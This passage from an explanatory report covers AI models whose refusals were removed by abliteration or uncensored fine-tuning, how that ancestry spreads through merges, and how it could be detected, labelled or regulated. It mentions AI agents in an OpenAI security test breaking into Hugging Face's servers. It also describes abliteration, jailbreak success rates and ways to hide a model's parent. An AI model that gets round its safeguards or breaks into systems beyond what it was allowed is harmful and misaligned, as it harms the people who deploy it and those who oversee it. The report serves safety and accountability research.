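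The benchmark cases that Bin Adil and Aamir describe don't include an abliterated model, so we don't know how well this works on real descendants. Even a clear result wouldn't identify the ancestor, because two people who abliterate the same assistant will probably find similar directions and make similar edits. A high λ isn't enough to tell whose version went into the merge, or whether the publisher removed the refusals afterwards. Uncensored fine-tunes are easier to tell apart, because separate training runs usually leave quite different task vectors.

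Comparing weights cannot identify a model trained on text that an uncensored model generated, because the two share no weights. Adding layers also defeats modelDNA, which found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, a model made by extending another from 32 to 48 layers. Someone who wants to hide a model's parent can rearrange or rotate the weights without changing what the model does. The singular values may still reveal the parent, but Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that defeat fingerprints previously thought robust.

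### Testing behaviour

Sending harmful prompts to a model shows directly whether it refuses them, whatever its card or weights suggest. Most users want to know this, but weak refusals are poor evidence of an abliterated or uncensored ancestor, because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken them.

A model's response rate depends on the prompts. Lin and colleagues tested 84 models that UFinder had labelled uncensored and 22 that it had labelled ordinary. The uncensored models answered 89% of the requests about malware but only 40% of those for adult content. The ordinary models answered 30% and 15%. An uncensored model tested only on adult requests could therefore have a response rate not far above that of an ordinary model tested only on malware requests. A small test is also imprecise. If a model answers about half of 55 prompts, its true response rate could plausibly be from 37% to 63%.

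Testing every model would take too long. Lin and colleagues put the time to install a model at ten minutes or more. At that rate, one machine would need over 13 years just to install the 700,000 language models they counted on the Hub in mid-2024. Installing the 744 uncensored merges in their census would take about five days, so testing is practical once another method has reduced the number of candidates.

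After several generations, a behavioural test can miss an uncensored ancestor, because a descendant refuses normally if intact parents have restored most of the refusal component. This may not matter to a user, but anyone estimating the share of models with uncensored ancestors would count too few.

Researchers have also tried to infer descent from behaviour other than refusals. Bin Adil and Aamir mention one method that compares two models' activations on the same inputs and another that builds family trees from models' outputs alone. Such methods might reveal that one model was trained on text generated by another, which comparing weights can't show. The activation method requires running both models, and a resemblance to a whole model family wouldn't show which member lacked refusals.

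When an ancestor is traceable, the three approaches can support one another. The cards lead from *MN Sappho a 12B* back to the abliterated Mistral assistant, and comparing weights could show how much of the abliteration remains. Because the recipes are public, someone could rebuild the chain with the ordinary assistant in place of the abliterated one and give both versions of Sappho the same harmful prompts. Any difference in refusals beyond the margin of error would come from the abliterated ancestor. If the ancestor is hidden, there is no recipe to follow, and an investigator would have to guess which uncensored models to compare.

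## Whether undisclosed ancestry matters and what could be done about it

Suppose a small company wants a chatbot for a storytelling app. It tries several merged models and picks the one with the liveliest prose. The model card doesn't mention refusals, but someone abliterated one of the model's ancestors two generations back, and enough of that edit survives that the chatbot will explain bomb-making to anyone who asks. The company may not find out until someone complains.

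The usual argument that inherited uncensored models add little risk, because such models are easy to get anyway, is largely true for people who want a model without refusals. It doesn't apply to the storytelling company, which wanted its model to refuse some requests.

### The unaware deployer and the deliberate misuser

In the storytelling example, one person removed the refusals, others merged and quantized the result, and the company deployed it to users. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that such long supply chains, often spread over several countries, make it easier for a single participant to introduce harmful behaviour and harder to determine who is accountable for it.

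The harm may go beyond the information a model provides. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the counterterrorism centre NCITE, said in the NPR story published by WXXI News that some abliterated models respond to a bomb plan with cheerful encouragement. He worries about the effect on people with no other social contact. Some of them could well be using a companionship or storytelling app and never have looked for an uncensored model.

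But a company can end up with a model that rarely refuses requests even if none of its ancestors were uncensored. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and some official releases refuse little to begin with. Disclosure of an uncensored ancestor would give the company a reason to test the model, but testing is still worthwhile when the model card doesn't mention one.

All the misuse NPR describes was deliberate. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. Someone on a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to a user who wanted help with scam calls. These anecdotes don't show that accidental deployment is rare, since companies have little reason to publicise their mistakes.

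People like these have plenty of models to choose from. Stokel-Walker (2026), in Transformer's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic. They may not even need a modified model. In Anthropic's tests, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3 refused about as often as Anthropic's own models, but two tricks that leave the weights unchanged got past its refusals in 64% and 92% of attempts. After Anthropic abliterated it, the model refused only 6% of the time. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells competing closed models, but the 6% figure is in line with the most thorough edits in other studies.

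A model that descends from an undisclosed uncensored ancestor probably adds little to deliberate misuse. It might attract someone seeking to misuse it if it were more capable than the openly uncensored models, but that person could instead abliterate a capable ordinary model, usually with little loss of ability. But the easy availability of uncensored models makes accidents more likely, because people who merge models have more uncensored parents to choose from.

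### The case for uncensored models

Hugging Face has itself had trouble with refusals. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security test broke into Hugging Face's servers. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish news report, quotes co-founder Thomas Wolf as saying that the safeguards of closed models blocked the company's analysis of the attack. After trying several closed models, the company switched to an open one that it could adapt and run on its own machines. The open model was GLM-5.2, according to TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM-5.2 AI model*.

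The case shows that refusals can get in a defender's way, but it doesn't show that defenders need abliterated weights, because neither report describes this GLM-5.2 as uncensored. TechRadar also quotes an analyst, Shrenik Kothari, who thinks companies should refine their access controls rather than remove safeguards. He was talking about closed American systems. Their owners can give verified defenders more freedom than other customers, but the publisher of a downloadable model has no such control.

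NPR's sources mention other legitimate uses. Noam Schwartz, who runs the security company Alice, cites catching criminals and security research, and Hunter thinks police could use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, compares AI models to search engines and objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable. He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. His argument overlaps with Hartford's reasons for making uncensored models.

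Many of these arguments came up in a September 2026 dispute over Abliteration.ai, a Palo Alto startup that began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 from which it had removed the refusals. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company offers the model for offensive security work and for testing AI agents, and suggests that it is aimed at developers annoyed by over-refusal. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, many customers complained that it declined harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology.

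In SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, one of the startup's founders, who goes by Devon, argues that defenders have to reproduce what attackers do and should be able to "move as fast as possible". Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, likens abliterated models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. Some security companies find such models valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing ones. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objects that US companies are selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

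Abliteration.ai responds that it places limits outside the model. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, advertises controls that let business customers set their own rules. According to SC Media, though, customers choose whether to use the moderation layer, and the company has no robust identity checks yet.

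Whether outside limits are enough depends on who runs the model. Casper and colleagues note that anyone who has the weights can easily switch off an external filter, so filters are almost useless against someone who downloads a model to misuse it. A company that wants a safe product has no reason to switch its filter off, so a filter could protect the storytelling app quite well if the company knew it needed one.

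According to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), Abliteration.ai doesn't offer its modified weights for download, so others can't merge or fine-tune them. But its website lists generating synthetic training data for other models as an intended use, and models trained on that data could also learn not to refuse.

None of these arguments for uncensored models justifies leaving their descendants unlabelled. A security tester who wants a model without refusals needs to know whether a given model refuses requests, and so does the storytelling company.

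### Why takedowns mostly miss descendants

Hugging Face lost 936 quantized copies of uncensored models when Triangle104's account disappeared. 10a Labs doesn't give a reason, so the owner may have deleted the copies. A takedown could remove copies in the same way, but Triangle104 had made these from other people's models, and anyone can quantize the originals again wherever they are still online.

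10a Labs argues that a model's availability no longer depends on the person who made it. Copies exist under separate accounts, in formats for different programs, and in other collections such as Ollama's, which Hugging Face doesn't control. If a model has k copies and each is removed with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − qᵏ.

With q at 90%, a model that exists in three places has a 27% chance of surviving. The Venice Edition, with its original and 73 copies, has a more than 99.9% chance. In practice, removals wouldn't be independent, because a few accounts make most of the copies and closing one could remove hundreds or thousands at once. Takedowns could therefore be fairly effective against obscure models, but much less effective against the popular ones that people are most likely to have built on.

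People also save copies of models they expect to be removed. In 2025, the image-model site Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised on Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep Heretic available in case hosts take down abliterated models.

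Even completely taking down a parent model wouldn't change its descendants, because each has its own full set of weights. It would stop new people from building on the parent, but it could also delete the only public record of why an existing descendant doesn't refuse. A host could keep that record by deleting only the weights and leaving the model card online with a note explaining the removal.

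### Hosting rules

Hugging Face's content policy covers some uncensored models. It bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a page from ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. Another ConductAtlas page, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, lists the penalties, which include removing content and closing accounts. It also quotes a requirement that, before uploading a model, users minimise the risk that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas classes this requirement as a rule for Australian users.

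Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but many others remained. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* mentions an October report that the site had removed a modified GLM-5.3 for violating its content policy. The two may be the same model.

One reason few models have been removed could be that the ban quoted above depends on what a model is for. An abliterated model advertised as a hacking tool clearly falls under it. The same weights advertised for fiction probably don't, and a role-play merge with an abliterated grandparent is even less like something "designed" to damage systems. Relying on publishers' descriptions to enforce the ban also gives them a reason to write less informative model cards, since an honest description could get a model removed when a vague one wouldn't.

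In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face encourages users and publishers to settle problems together and promises to intervene "only when necessary". Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes on its *Hugging Face* page that the company says it removes models that breach its policies, but that users have reportedly uploaded models that can generate non-consensual or other harmful material.

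Break-ins at AI platforms could push hosts to let only verified members publish. Clubic points out in *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* that this would make it harder for independent researchers and amateurs to take part. Discussing the break-ins in the same article, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of public policy, concedes that the site is necessarily permissive towards contributors. Requiring verification also wouldn't do much about undisclosed ancestry, because a verified member can leave the base-model field empty as easily as anyone else.

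### Licences and legal duties

Licence terms are among the few things that are supposed to pass from a parent model to its descendants. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) cites research showing that developers of open-weight models increasingly use licences with standard restrictions on behaviour. Google's licence for Gemma 2 bans attempts to override or circumvent safety filters, and it requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass the restrictions on.

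It is debatable whether the clause in the Gemma licence covers abliteration. 10a Labs, for example, distinguishes refusals trained into a model from external filters. The clause may deter some careful publishers. Young released the edited models from his 2026 study except for the five based on Gemma 2, possibly because of the licence. Others have not been deterred. Of the entries in the 10a Labs census that derive from Western models, 17% are based on Gemma.

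Enforcement is hard to see from outside. Stanford CRFM's 2024 blog post *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, which shares its title with the licence study, reports that all ten leading developers in a 2023 index published rules on use, but only three disclosed how they enforced them. A developer can't cut off someone who has already downloaded the weights. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which covers many Qwen and Mistral models, contain no ban of this kind.

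In the EU, the AI Act can make someone who modifies a general-purpose model legally responsible as its provider. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this normally happens only when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. A hobbyist who abliterates or merges a model is far below that threshold, because abliterating even a large model takes a few dollars' worth of computing, compared with millions for training it, and merging involves no training. The threshold is only an indication, though, and one could argue that removing a large model's refusals changes its risk enough to make the modifier a provider.

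US federal law requires even less. Gizmodo reported in September 2026 that no federal policy makes developers build particular safeguards into their models. The month before, the Trump administration had introduced a framework that lets large developers voluntarily submit new models for a safety check before release, but it exempts open-source models. In late April, NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of the House of Representatives. One of them, Andy Ogles, said it was frightening how readily available such software was.

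A general duty to add safeguards would also be hard to apply to a chain of descendants. The person who merged an uncensored model that isn't labeled as one may know as little about it as the company that deployed the merge. A duty to record a new model's direct parents would be easier to meet, because everyone who makes a merge or fine-tune knows which files they started from.

### Training that resists removal

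Before releasing a model, developers could also make its refusals harder to remove. Young's review of such defences describes one training method that cut the success rate of an attack on the refusal mechanism of Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. Another kept the drop in refusals after abliteration to at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% for ordinary models.

Results for other defences are much weaker. An attacker who could make many attempts at abliteration and keep the best succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against defences designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning, compared with 99% against an undefended model. Young also warns that defences built to hide or protect a refusal direction may become less useful as newer removal methods stop relying on one. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic goal is to make removal difficult.

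Making refusals harder to remove is less useful when later models can inherit the removal, because only one person has to do the work. If a resistant model takes a specialist a month of work instead of the few minutes Heretic needs, most hobbyists will give up. But once the specialist publishes the result, anyone can copy it, merge it or build on it. Better training also doesn't change the models already on the Hub, which will remain available as parents.

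Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining text may hold up better over several generations. A model that never learned how to make a biological weapon can't explain it after losing its refusals, and neither can its descendants unless someone trains them on that knowledge or merges them with a model that has it. Casper and colleagues report that filtering data on entire scientific fields seems to produce durable protection, whereas filtering toxic text does not. One attempt at filtering, applied to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, was ineffective. Filtering also may not be able to separate skills that attackers and defenders share, as in computer security.

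Young's review includes a defence in which developers expect people to remove a model's refusals, so they train it to give false answers to most hazardous questions. These answers may frustrate someone trying to misuse the model, but a toxicologist or security tester using a descendant with undisclosed ancestry might believe them. A defence like this would therefore make disclosure more important.

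### Labels that pass from parent to child

If a publisher or moderator marked a model as uncensored, the host's software could automatically display a notice on the page of every recorded descendant. A model would get the label if its own maker removed refusals or if any of its parents had the label. Readers of the *MN Sappho a 12B* page, for example, would immediately see that it has uncensored ancestry, which they now have to trace through two generations of model cards.

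A label that never expires would soon become uninformative. If 5% of the available parents had it and people merged six models at a time, the share of labelled merges after two rounds would be

1 − 0.95³⁶ = 84%,

assuming that all 36 grandparents were different models chosen at random. Real merges reuse the same parents, so the share would rise more slowly. Even so, many of the labelled models would probably refuse normally, thanks to their other ancestors.

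The label should therefore list ancestry and behaviour separately. Before any test, a notice could read "An ancestor of this model had its refusals removed; nobody has tested this version." After a test, the notice could give the model's response rate next to the original assistant's, along with a rating of how harmful the answers were. Quantized copies could show their source's result, but each new merge or fine-tune would need its own test.

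The weak point is the base-model field, which a publisher who doesn't want the label could leave blank. Hugging Face could make the field compulsory for merges and fine-tunes, which would burden hobbyists much less than identity checks would. Training programs could fill it in automatically, as MergeKit does for merges. That would probably prevent most careless omissions. Finding a deliberately omitted parent would still require comparing weights. Casper and colleagues count tracing models' origins as an open problem.

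The storytelling company doesn't have to wait for any of this. Before launch, it could send the chatbot a few hundred harmful prompts and read the answers. If they are bad, it could choose another model or put a filter between the chatbot and its users. The test is worth running even if the model card lists no uncensored ancestor.
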